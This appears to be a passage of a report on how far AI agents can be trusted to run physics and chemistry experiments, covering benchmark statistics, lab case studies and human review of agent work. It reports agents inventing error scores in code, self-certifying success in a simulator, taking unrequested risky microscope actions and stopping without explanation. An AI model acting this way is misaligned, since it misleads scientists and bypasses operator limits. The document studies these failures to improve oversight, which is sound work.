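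Quantum-Harbor has two isolated parts. The agent works in one, with its harness, its files and a set of MCP tools. It can use the tools to read the device's specifications and a laboratory notebook, and to submit experiments and a final answer. Each experiment returns raw records, such as one string of digits per shot. The other part, which the agent can't see, contains the simulated device with its true properties, a log of every experiment and the grader.

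The grader first checks whether the answer has the required form and evidence. If it doesn't, the grader rejects it without judging the physics. Depending on the task, the grader may then recompute a reported number from the raw data in the log, or compare that number with the device's true value. If the answer is a calibration or a design, the grader can run it again on fresh simulated data.

This prevents an agent from passing with an invented number, such as the error scores that Claude Haiku 4.5 typed into its code in the gravitational-wave tasks. A real laboratory can copy much of the method, including testing calibrations on new data, but it can't compare an answer with a true value that nobody knows. Recomputing a number helps only if the second program uses the right analysis.

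The task writers set only the kinds of traps that occur in real laboratories. For example, a notebook entry may be out of date, but the agent can see that it is a notebook entry. The writers also tell the agent the limits on time and measurements.

### The outdated notebook

One of the tasks is to tune a decoder for a two-qubit gate. Physical qubits are error-prone, so engineers spread the information of one "logical" qubit over a patch of many physical ones and repeatedly measure checks on the patch. The decoder is an ordinary program that works out the most likely errors from the pattern of check results, called the syndrome. Its settings have to reflect how often each error occurs and which errors tend to occur together.

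The gate is a CNOT, which flips one logical qubit if another is in state 1. The simulated machine performs it by lattice surgery, which merges patches and splits them again. The chip has 114 qubits, with three small patches, a region for joining them and a larger patch that only stores information.

The notebook contains earlier measurements on separate patches and a recommendation to use the resulting decoder settings for the gate as well. But merging the patches creates correlated errors along the seam. These errors were absent from the earlier measurements because separate patches have no seam.

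In a simplified example, two qubits on the seam each fail in 1% of cycles. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in 0.01% of cycles, but a shared cause might raise this to 0.5%. A different, single error produces the same syndrome and occurs in 0.1% of cycles. A decoder with the old settings treats the failures as independent, so it rates the single error ten times as likely as the pair and chooses it. With the shared cause, the pair is five times as likely as the single error, so the decoder is wrong in five out of six such cases.

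An agent that follows the notebook makes no programming mistake, and its settings come from real measurements and may work well on the storage patch. The strongest agents measured the merged patches instead. To pass, an agent had to keep the storage error below 0.1% per cycle, the average error of the gate's eight test circuits below 17.5%, and the error of each circuit below 18.5%. On fresh data, the best run had a storage error of 0.067% per cycle and an average circuit error of 13.1%.

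A user who knows nothing about decoders could have caught this mistake by asking whether the agent had tested its settings in the arrangement where they would be used.

### From 78% to 3%

Guo, Li and colleagues tested 17 systems from eight companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Each system made three attempts at every task, with three hours per attempt, internet access and a very high reasoning setting. They did not test any GPT-6 or Claude Fable model.

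On QIQCBench's pass–fail tasks, the best system passed 78% of its attempts and the worst passed 3%. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *全球17大顶级AI实验室大逃杀！惨遭集体翻车，GPT-5.6与Opus断层领先* (2026), puts GPT-5.6 and Opus clearly ahead of the rest. Scores on a benchmark of business tasks predicted these results poorly. Eight of the systems had scored between 54% and 62% on that benchmark, but they covered almost the whole range of scores on QIQCBench.

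Of the 39 tasks, 37 were solved by at least one system, and six of those were solved only by the top three systems. In one of the two unsolved tasks, the agent measures an unknown 60-qubit circuit that has six adjustable settings. The software reveals 40 new combinations of settings only after the agent has finished measuring, so the agent can't choose its measurements to suit them. For each combination, it has to predict the correlations between all 1,770 pairs of qubits.

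Simulation and many-particle physics was the hardest category and the closest to the Pasqal experiments. The top three systems passed 64% of their attempts in this category, while the other fourteen passed 4%.

The results were also inconsistent across attempts. Each of the 17 systems tried each of the 39 tasks three times, which makes 663 pairs of system and task. In 249 of these pairs at least one attempt passed, but all three passed in only 34% of the 249. Given the total of 479 passes, about 60 pairs had two passes and just over 100 had one.

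| Passes in three attempts | Pairs of system and task |
|---|---|
| None | 414 |
| One | about 104 |
| Two | about 60 |
| Three | about 85 |

We can use these counts to estimate how well one success predicts another. If a system had passed a task once, another of its attempts at the same task passed about 66% of the time. If someone had watched a successful demonstration and then relied on the next run, that run would have failed about a third of the time.

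The best system's 78% corresponds to 91 passes in 117 attempts. Two of the tasks were not solved by any system, so the best system passed all three attempts on at least 17 tasks and at most 30. The published figures are not detailed enough to give an exact count.

### How many of the answers were wrong?

For trust, the share of wrong answers among those a user would receive is the more important figure, because an attempt that produces no answer wastes time but misleads nobody. The 1,989 attempts at the pass–fail tasks divide as follows, with the last two counts approximate because the published split between them is a rounded percentage.

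| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 479 | 24% |
| No answer | 937 | 47% |
| Rejected for its form or missing evidence | about 264 | 13% |
| Acceptable in form, but wrong | about 309 | 16% |

The grader judged the physics of about 788 answers, and about 309 of them (39%) were wrong. A user without such a grader would also have seen many of the answers it rejected for their form, some of which may have been right. Depending on how many were right, between 29% and 54% of all the answers were wrong.

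These figures combine strong and weak systems, so they are too pessimistic for someone who uses the best one. That system failed 26 times out of 117, so it gave a wrong answer in the proper form at most 22% of the time. That rate is lower if some of the failures were missing or badly formatted answers. But even a rate well below 22% would be too high for many experiments if nobody checked the results.

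Many of the failures came from poor experimental judgement. Agents relied on outdated values, managed their budgets badly or submitted answers that left out results they already had. Seven systems ran out of budget before answering in more than 60% of their attempts, often while still running experiments. A longer time limit might have let some of these attempts pass, but it might also have produced more wrong answers.

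Conditions other than the time limit also affect the scores. The two Anthropic systems ran in Claude Code, the three from OpenAI in Codex and the other twelve in a harness called OpenCode, so a low score may come from the harness as well as the model. Quantum-Harbor can connect to real processors, but every attempt used simulated ones, so the results don't show how the agents would handle faults that the simulator leaves out. The main results compare the systems with one another, not with human experimentalists.

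QIQCBench is not fully independent of Q-DevBench, the benchmark of virtual instruments. Siyu Cheng is a lead author of both, and Jiaqi Cai is a lead author of Q-DevBench and a corresponding author of QIQCBench. Similar findings from the two therefore support each other less than findings from two unconnected groups would.

### What 91 out of 117 tells us

If the best system repeated the whole benchmark, it probably wouldn't pass exactly 91 attempts again. A confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval includes every rate p for which the observed share k/n lies within z standard errors:

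$$\left|\frac{k}{n}-p\right| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If s stands for the observed share k/n, solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval:

$$p = \frac{s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Guo, Li and colleagues use z = 1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 68%. For 91 passes in 117 attempts, the interval runs from 74% to 81%. At the more usual 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the interval runs from 69% to 84%. A simpler textbook formula, k/n plus or minus a margin, gives similar answers here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For example, after three passes in three attempts, it gives 100% with a margin of zero.

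Both intervals assume 117 independent attempts, but there were only 39 tasks. A system that passes a task once is more likely to pass it again, so the second and third attempts add less information than attempts at new tasks would. In the extreme case where all three attempts at each task agreed, the sample would effectively be 39 results, and the 95% interval would run from 63% to 88%. Guo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In Q-DevBench, Cai and colleagues accounted for the dependence between repeated runs by grouping them by task before calculating error bars.

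Smaller tests often can't rank models. In *NeutronGym* (2026), which tests the design of neutron instruments, Claude Sonnet 5 passed seven of 16 tasks in a single attempt and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed four. The 95% intervals for their pass rates are 23% to 67% and 10% to 49%, which overlap widely. The published analysis found no significant difference between any two models.

### How much a clean record proves

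Someone who wants to let an agent run without review may want to test it first and allow it only if it never fails. The length of the test then limits how often the agent could still be failing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

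$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first row applies to the roughly 85 pairs in QIQCBench that passed all three attempts. Some of them probably passed by luck, because a system that succeeds 70% of the time passes three times in a row in 34% of cases.

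If a task takes three hours on real hardware, 30 runs take almost four days of machine time and 300 take more than five weeks. The 1% level is therefore realistic for quick, routine measurements, but rarely for a whole experiment. A single failure in 30 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 9.5% to about 15%. That run should still be counted if someone has since fixed the problem, because the fixed agent is a new one and needs its own test.

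The calculation also assumes that the check detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, 300 runs with no visible failure put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If it cannot detect a certain kind of error, no number of runs will reveal that error. The labelling bug in the Pasqal work could have gone undetected through hundreds of runs if the only test had been whether the final colouring was valid.

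### Repeating one task doesn't test the others

An agent's failure rate depends on the task. Thirty Ramsey measurements without an error help predict whether it will get the next one right under similar conditions, but they are almost no help in predicting whether it will choose the right observable for a new phase of matter.

In QIQCBench, about 85 of the 663 pairs of system and task passed all three attempts. If every pair had the same 24% chance of passing each attempt, only about nine would have done so, so some pairs must have been much more reliable than others.

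*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports something similar for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. About 78% of the variation in its repeated scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same task. Of the 24 tasks that the model passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time. Reliability can also be hard to measure consistently. In these runs, the results varied on about a quarter of the tasks. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, they varied on 23, compared with about 13 expected if the 50 had been selected at random.

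Past results may not help much in choosing an agent for a new task. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, Johnson and Abshire (2026) collected 1,949 runs by 105 versions of an agent that controls X-ray microscopes. They trained a statistical model on these runs to predict which attempts would pass, then measured the probability that it would rank a random pass above a random failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.78 for new versions of the agent on tasks in its training data, but 0.55 on tasks that weren't.

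That test was rather strict, because the statistical model was given each agent's setup but no information about the new task, not even whether it involved writing code. The agents also used language models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, a laboratory often has little more information than this when it picks an agent for its first experiment of a new kind.

Agents can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage analyses. On one type of task, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of three attempts at every task, and the same failures recurred when they tried again. A user who gets different answers to a repeated request knows something is wrong, but matching answers may also be wrong because they all rest on the same outdated notebook.

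### Repeated tests with newer models

Newer models have also repeated parts of real experiments. In the graphene work at Stanford and SLAC, Gomez and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 measure the four-layer device twice with the full set of written procedures. It identified the right stacking order both times, but in the second session it also wrongly concluded that the device had two regions with different electron densities. The two sessions lasted 13 and 14 hours. With the same procedures, Claude Opus 5 stopped after 5.5 hours without completing the suggested measurements or explaining why it stopped. Its answer was right, but it stated lower confidence than the expert had.

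Sessions this long are too expensive to repeat dozens of times, so Gomez and colleagues repeated a single decision instead. They took the record of one Fable 5 session up to the point where the agent had to design its main measurement, a map of the device's resistance at different electron densities and magnetic fields. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to design that map without running it. Each model produced up to 20 designs with the written procedures and up to 20 with only the software tools.

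A fixed program scored each design from 0 to 1 by how well its map would distinguish the possible stacking orders. Designs that would take more than eight hours scored zero. All six models scored higher on average with the procedures. Without them, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Fable 5.1 scored lowest, so newer models weren't necessarily more reliable. Opus 5.5 did well without the procedures and gained least from them.

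The procedures also made every model's designs more consistent in how finely they sampled the magnetic field and how well they covered the expected signals. The typical planned measuring time fell from 5.5 to 4.4 hours, and the number of designs that would take more than eight hours fell from 29 to 15. A laboratory may therefore be able to make an agent more reliable by writing down its own measurement procedures, without waiting for a better model.

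Of the 300 attempts, 61 produced no design, almost always because the model planned another preliminary check instead. In all but two of these, the model had the procedures, which recommend such checks. The scores exclude these attempts, although an extra check may sometimes have been the better decision.

All the attempts concern one decision about one device, and the same group wrote the procedures and the scoring program. The group settled on the scoring program and main comparison before grading the designs, which makes it less likely that they chose a measure to suit the results. Other laboratories could apply this approach to their own records, since it needs no instrument time. They would learn how often an agent plans a poor measurement, but not how often it misreads the data from a good one.

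## Microscopes, beamlines and chemistry robots

Agents also operate microscopes, X-ray beamlines, accelerators and chemistry robots. If their code fails there in the same ways, the problems are not specific to quantum processors.

### An atomic force microscope

An atomic force microscope (AFM) moves a tiny tip across a surface and records the height, and often the friction, at each point. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 tasks on a real AFM, from changing one setting to taking an image and measuring its roughness. They ran every task three times with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All four models are now several generations old, so the types of error are more useful than the scores.

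GPT-4o did best, with 65% (partly correct answers earned half marks), and GPT-3.5 scored 32.8%. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on tasks that needed only the manual, such as changing a setting, but 33.3% on tasks that needed only image analysis. Cai and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models on Q-DevBench, which includes scanning-microscope tasks.

Some of this gap on the AFM may exist because the agent had more help with some tasks than with others. The researchers had prepared working code examples for operating the microscope, which the agent adapted, and had written functions for friction and roughness. For other image analysis, the agent wrote its own code without examples.

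Mandal and colleagues hid from the model the parts of the manual on critical operations, such as aligning the laser, where a small coding error could seriously damage the instrument. They didn't have a person approve each action, because waiting would have slowed the system down. Hiding instructions is a weaker protection than a limit in the driver, because a model may still produce a hidden command, either from its training data or by guessing.

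The agents sometimes did things that nobody had requested. When the instruction was only to change the cantilever, the flexible strip that carries the tip, GPT-4o also made tip movements that could have been risky. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and saw it in other models too. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 15% of attempts and wrote faulty code in 21.7%. (All its error categories add up to 38%, but its stated total is 29%, so some attempts probably count more than once.)

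Unrequested steps may not cause an error message, and the final answer was sometimes right even when the model took them. The researchers found these steps by checking the logs and the microscope's own software by hand.

One of their demonstrations used a good check for an unknown surface. An AFM scans each line forwards and then backwards, and the two scans should match. The agent ran a prewritten program that adjusted the microscope's feedback settings over 45 images. The similarity between the two scans, where 1 is a perfect match, was between 0.39 and 0.77 in the first images and rose to 0.82. This check would miss a wrong height calibration, because that distorts both scans equally.

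Newer tests aren't directly comparable. *LabOSBench* (2026) has agents click through simulated instrument screens, including those of an electron microscope. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have worked on a real scanning tunnelling microscope, but their task was to prepare its tip.

### One beamline, simulated and real

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and a beamline is a station where researchers aim the X-rays at a sample. Researchers have tested agents on a simulation of a beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and later on the beamline itself.

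van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *EnvTrace*, tested 31 models on the simulated version, which has motors and a heating stage that respond to the same commands as the real ones. Their software records every change that a program makes and compares the list with that of a reference program. On 116 simple commands, the leading models scored above 95%. The other 20 tasks needed loops or conditions, and two beamline scientists wrote programs for these as well. The table shows a selection of results, all for models that newer ones have replaced.

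| Author of the code | Average score | Passed the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Beamline scientist 1 | 94% | 55% |
| Beamline scientist 2 | 85% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50% | 10% |

This is one of the few direct comparisons between models and working specialists, and the best models scored about as well as the specialists. The specialists' code had an advantage because someone debugged it in the simulator before the scoring. But the scores measure similarity to a reference program, not error rates. For example, a program that leaves the sample at its last position may lose marks if the reference program moves it back.

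Two programs written for the same request show that the score can be a poor measure of whether code works. The user wanted a map of 12 points, spanning 0 to 0.3 mm in one direction and 0 to 0.6 mm in the other. GPT-5 wrote a zigzag scan, which saves time but scored only 65% because the order differed from the reference. The open model Athene-v2 wrote a program that moved the sample *by* each coordinate instead of *to* it. If the sample starts at zero, the last measurement is at 1.8 and 3.6 mm. This program scored 53%, not far below the zigzag, but on a real beamline it would have taken most of its 12 measurements in the wrong places.

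GPT-5's program also has a hidden assumption that the sample starts at zero. It never moves the sample there, so it covers the wrong area if the sample starts anywhere else.

The simulator doesn't produce X-ray images, so it can reveal a wrong movement but can't show that a correctly executed scan covered an empty part of the sample.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, November 2026) describes experiments on the real beamline by a team that includes some of the same researchers. The team used a group of Claude Code agents to map films of tiny crystals in three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. One agent led the group, and others ran the beamline, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. A single scientist directed them. The team estimates that a basic experiment of this kind now takes about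 an hour to set up, down from roughly six.

Established libraries controlled the instrument, did the basic X-ray analysis and handled the statistics for choosing the next point. The agents wrote the code that connected and configured these libraries, as well as code for extra analysis, such as searching for unexpected peaks. The scientist authorised changes to the experiment, and anyone could stop the separate program that linked the agents to the beamline.

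The most instructive mistake was a setting that had no effect. The lead agent confirmed that the smallest allowed step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist then noticed on a plot that all the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the points found and fixed the fault in its code. The lead agent had checked the setting but not the positions, although a short program could have compared the two.

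Luthra and colleagues kept every message and later had Claude Opus 5.5 trace who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. The scientist caught an agent's error in 18% of all corrections in the first and third sessions and 8% in the second. Agents caught most of the rest, often by reading code and logs, whereas the scientist often had to look at the results. In one case the scientist caught, the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and in another the analysis had assigned directions to places without a valid peak.

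The agents also corrected the scientist, who had given them a value that was off by a factor of ten and pointed them to the wrong data folder. Having an expert present helped, but the expert's instructions needed checking too. The audit covers only errors somebody noticed, so it can't show how many the group missed.

### Accelerators

At the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California, an agent has access to the accelerator's controls. A mistake that loses the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes one request to this agent, from a user who wanted to know whether the size of the electron beam depends on the direction in which certain magnets move, an effect called hysteresis.

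The agent wrote three scripts. The first found each magnet's recent range of positions, the second moved the magnets back and forth while recording the beam size, and the third plotted the results. People had already built the database of control channels, the tools for searching it and the link to old data. An operator had to approve every command that could change the machine. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

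The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as expected. This is reassuring but not very strong evidence that the code was right, because a script that recorded a channel unrelated to the magnets would have produced the same result. One successful demonstration also doesn't establish a failure rate.

Accelerator physicists can practise on simulators, but a simulator can reward the wrong behaviour. *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026) describes agents that wrote start-up programs for a simulated accelerator. In one early version, a program could effectively certify its own success, and beams that survived one turn were counted as having survived 500. The simulator also gave the programs the true alignment errors, which operators of a real accelerator don't know. The researchers later hid those values and used separate software to check whether the beam had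 survived.

Agents have an easier job when failure is obvious. In *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026), a supervised agent tuned ion sources, which produce beams of charged atoms. It got a beam about as often as experienced operators had in the past. In three of the experiments, 21 of 23 shots gave a usable beam. Both failures came after the settings had reached fairly high levels, and the lack of a beam was visible in the same shot.

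### A robot at a chemistry bench

In *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 ran a robot arm at the University of Notre Dame. (This Xu is not the one who led the calibration of 112 qubits in Beijing.) The agent poured liquids, heated a beaker, measured electrical conductivity and finally made a conductive gel. The hot plate had no computer connection, so the arm turned its knob while a camera read the display.

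The agent wrote the programs for handling vessels, pouring and measuring, and saved them for later runs. The researchers supplied three written skills and a motion server, which checks every movement of the arm. They also reviewed the saved material between runs and corrected some notes, but they never changed the agent's programs.

An operator enabled motion at the start and answered the agent's requests, but didn't approve each movement. The server rejected movements that were too fast or outside the joints' limits. It also kept the gripper out of zones the agent had marked around obstacles, so an obstacle the agent didn't mark had no such protection.

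Before reading an instrument, the agent had to record its assumption about what had just happened, which the reading then confirmed or contradicted. In the gel experiment, the agent recorded that it was holding a lid, but the camera images showed the lid on the bench, so it picked the lid up again.

Of the 14 runs in which the agent could save and reuse its programs, 11 met every criterion. The other three were the first three attempts at pouring equal amounts of water into two dishes. In the third, the agent measured about 0.8 g of water still arriving after it had stopped pouring. It saved a rule to stop pouring that far short of the target weight, and the next two runs filled both dishes correctly.

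Xu and colleagues also ran four comparison runs that started without saved programs. Two met every criterion, one missed two of the three pouring criteria, and the operator stopped the fourth after it cracked a mould. Each condition was run only once, so the benefit of saved programs is plausible but uncertain.

The gel experiment passed all eight of its criteria, but none of them tested whether the conductivity was right. The agent's two gels came from the same mixture, yet one measured 0.71 S/m and the other 1.12 S/m, which is 58% higher. A gel made by hand measured 0.71 S/m. Xu and colleagues point out that all three values lie between the 0.01 and 2.2 S/m reported for similar gels, but that range is so wide that a result wrong by a factor of ten could also fall within it.

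Planning a procedure can be harder than carrying out a familiar one. Xu and colleagues cite a test in a robotic chemistry laboratory where experts judged only 24.9% of 607 agent-planned protocols executable. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, an agent with 17 prewritten tasks as building blocks correctly planned how to weigh one vial in all ten trials. But ten trials are few, and weighing a vial is about as simple as laboratory tasks get.

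*PRISM* (2026) notes that standard simulators catch syntax errors in robot scripts but that physical failures still occur. *AEGIS* (2026) describes two kinds of silent failure in liquid-handling robots. The program may break a rule of the biological test, or the robot may fail to carry out a step and not log the failure.

### Comparing the instruments

The next table compares the instruments on four features that might explain where agents' code can be trusted. All the entries are judgements based on the published descriptions, including the entries for public code, which nobody has counted across all these instruments.

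| Instrument | When a bad result shows | Simulator | Can an action be undone? | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasqal's quantum processors | A failed job at once, a wrong observable only to someone who knows what to look for | Yes, including the physics | Yes, by running the job again | Open library, few examples |
| Atomic force microscope | A poor image in under a minute, a wrong analysis only after a separate check | Not used in the benchmark | Settings can, damage to the tip can't | Little, but the researchers supplied examples |
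| Brookhaven beamline | Often within minutes, if someone looks at the plots | Yes, but only of the controls | Movements can, radiation damage can't | Shared open libraries |
| Advanced Light Source | A lost beam at once, a wrong channel perhaps never | Simulators exist for accelerators | Settings can, but a lost beam costs at least 30 minutes | Shared control software, local channel names |
| Notre Dame robot | A bad pour in seconds, a bad gel after hours or not at all | Not used | Mostly not | Open robot software, vendor's examples |

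How quickly a bad result shows best explains the differences. The robot couldn't undo a pour and had no simulator, but its agent corrected the pouring rule because the balance gave an immediate reading to compare with the target. Pasqal's agent had a good simulator and could repeat any job, yet it missed two errors because the wrong results looked reasonable. The gel's conductivity had the same problem, since almost any value would have looked reasonable.

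Even when a result appears quickly, a person or program still has to compare it with the original request. The beamline's 0.05 mm grid was visible as soon as the points were plotted, but the agents didn't detect it.

Whether an action can be undone affects how closely people supervise it. At the Advanced Light Source, they approve every change. A simulator catches wrong commands better than wrong conclusions. A lack of public code probably caused many of GPT-4o's errors on the microscope, but it may matter less for newer models that can read the documentation. Claude Opus 5.5 used the vendor's help pages and example script to write a program for the conductivity meter, and completed its first measurement in under 15 minutes of working time.

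Five cases can't establish this explanation. The models range from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, so results may differ between two instruments because one was tested with a newer model. The tasks and the amount of supervision also differ, and laboratories are more likely to publish demonstrations that worked.

With so few cases, some feature may also fit by luck. Suppose someone labels four instruments as successes or failures, then rates each of the four features as present or absent by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one feature matches all four outcomes is

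$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2^4}\right)^4 \approx 23\%$$

An experiment on a single instrument would be more convincing. Xu and colleagues' robot could repeat the water-pouring task with the same model and saved programs, once with live readings from the balance and once with the readings withheld until the end. If the speed of feedback matters as much as it seems to, the agent should miss the target more often without live readings.

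## Deciding what an expert must review

An expert can't check everything an agent does, so a laboratory has to decide what the expert should look at. "Expert review" can mean four different jobs, which find different errors and take very different amounts of time.

### Four kinds of review

In a specification review, before anything runs, an expert reads the plan, including the physical parameters, the range of each sweep and the observable. In a code review, the expert reads the program. In a raw-data review, the expert looks at the unprocessed records, such as the strings of digits from the first few shots. In a conclusion review, the expert asks whether the numbers support the claim and what else could have produced them.

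The table applies each review to four errors from the earlier examples and experiments. The entries are judgements and assume the reviewer knows the device.

| Error | Specification | Code | Raw data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive strength entered as 1 instead of 2π | Misses it, because the plan correctly says 1 MHz | Finds it | Finds it, because only 6% of shots show an excited atom | May find it |
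| Density used to identify a pattern | Finds it | Usually misses it, because the code is correct | Misses it | Finds it |
| Digits assigned to the wrong atoms | Misses it | Finds it if the reviewer checks the order | Finds it if the reviewer traces digits to atoms | May mistake it for a hardware fault |
| Search stops just short of the superconducting region | Finds it if the plan states the range | Usually misses it | Finds it if the reviewer checks the range covered | Finds it if the reviewer asks about the range |

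No single review reliably finds all four errors, but reviewing both the specification and the raw data could find them all without anyone reading the code. Other errors may need a different pair of reviews.

The specification usually takes the least effort to review, since it is short and correcting it at that stage uses no machine time. The time needed to review code varies most. Barnes, an astronomer, writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) that an agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes and that validating them can take days or weeks. If a laboratory saves a program and reuses it, one review covers every later run. Raw data may take only minutes to inspect, but each run produces new data. A conclusion can take longest to review, since the reviewer may ask for another measurement, but this review is needed only for results that somebody will rely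 on.

### What scientists check in practice

Many scientists check generated code less thoroughly than any of these reviews would. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 researchers at an American university and read chat logs from ten of them. Most were confident they could recognise bad code, but the logs contained errors they had missed.

One researcher asked ChatGPT for a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over twice the intended window, and a block labelled "merge close bursts" didn't merge anything. The researcher accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it. Another researcher asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of camera-control code. It added the feature but removed the lines that turned the camera on, and the researcher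 discovered the next day that a night's data was missing. These examples don't give an error rate, but they show that both kinds of failure occur in ordinary laboratory work.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had judged the result.

| Check | Share of accounts that mention it |
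|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

In the survey of the open-source quantum community, 79% said they review generated code by hand, about four times the share here. That survey questioned different people and asked which methods they use at all. Respondents may also have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention. Still, the gap suggests that people who sometimes read the code don't read it every time. One researcher admitted to reading less as a program grew longer and more complicated.

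Most of these researchers used ChatGPT, so running the code gave them new information. An agent runs its code before it reports a result, so a user who only runs it again learns very little.

A scientist's confidence isn't a good guide to how well they checked the code. O'Brien and colleagues found no reliable link between respondents' confidence in their evaluation and the checks they reported. Confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task.

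### Experts can follow bad advice

An expert who reviews the code may still miss errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. Training the reviewers helped little. The trials used manuscripts rather than control programs, but nothing suggests that code is easier to check.

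People also tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made automation bias more likely.

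Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue images abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their real work.

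The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Reviewers may likewise approve faulty code, because reading several hundred unfamiliar lines takes much more work than clicking "approve".

A laboratory can reduce the problem by having reviewers decide what result they expect before they see the agent's. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI's answer when they had to work on the task themselves first. A physicist could write down the expected share of excited atoms before opening the agent's plot, which takes a minute and would expose the 6%.

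### Twice the output and no more reverts

Experience at one software company seems to suggest that people can safely review less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company that wanted to double code changes per engineer. The average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

The number of reviewers didn't keep up. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

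He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. Suppose 2% of changes visibly break something and another 2% contain silent errors. If the silent errors double, the revert rate stays at 2%.

This matters more in a laboratory than at a software company, where customers complain when a feature stops working. A wrong correlation length doesn't stop anything from working, and the sign error in Chang's program went unnoticed for years while other scientists cited the results. He and colleagues also looked for follow-up fixes only within 7 and 14 days of a change. A low revert rate is therefore good evidence about visible failures but weak evidence about silent ones.

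### Can another model do the review?

A second model is far cheaper than an expert reviewer, and good models find a useful share of errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, so using several different reviewers helps. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, so a system that raised many groundless objections could still have scored well.

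*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports similarly wide differences between systems on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems detected 57–73% of the subtle errors that the researchers inserted, but two open models built for reviewing detected less than 5% of even the blatant ones. Claude Code was among the strongest when it had to write a structured review, but it found only 28.8% of all the errors in the astrophysics papers when its reviews were free-form.

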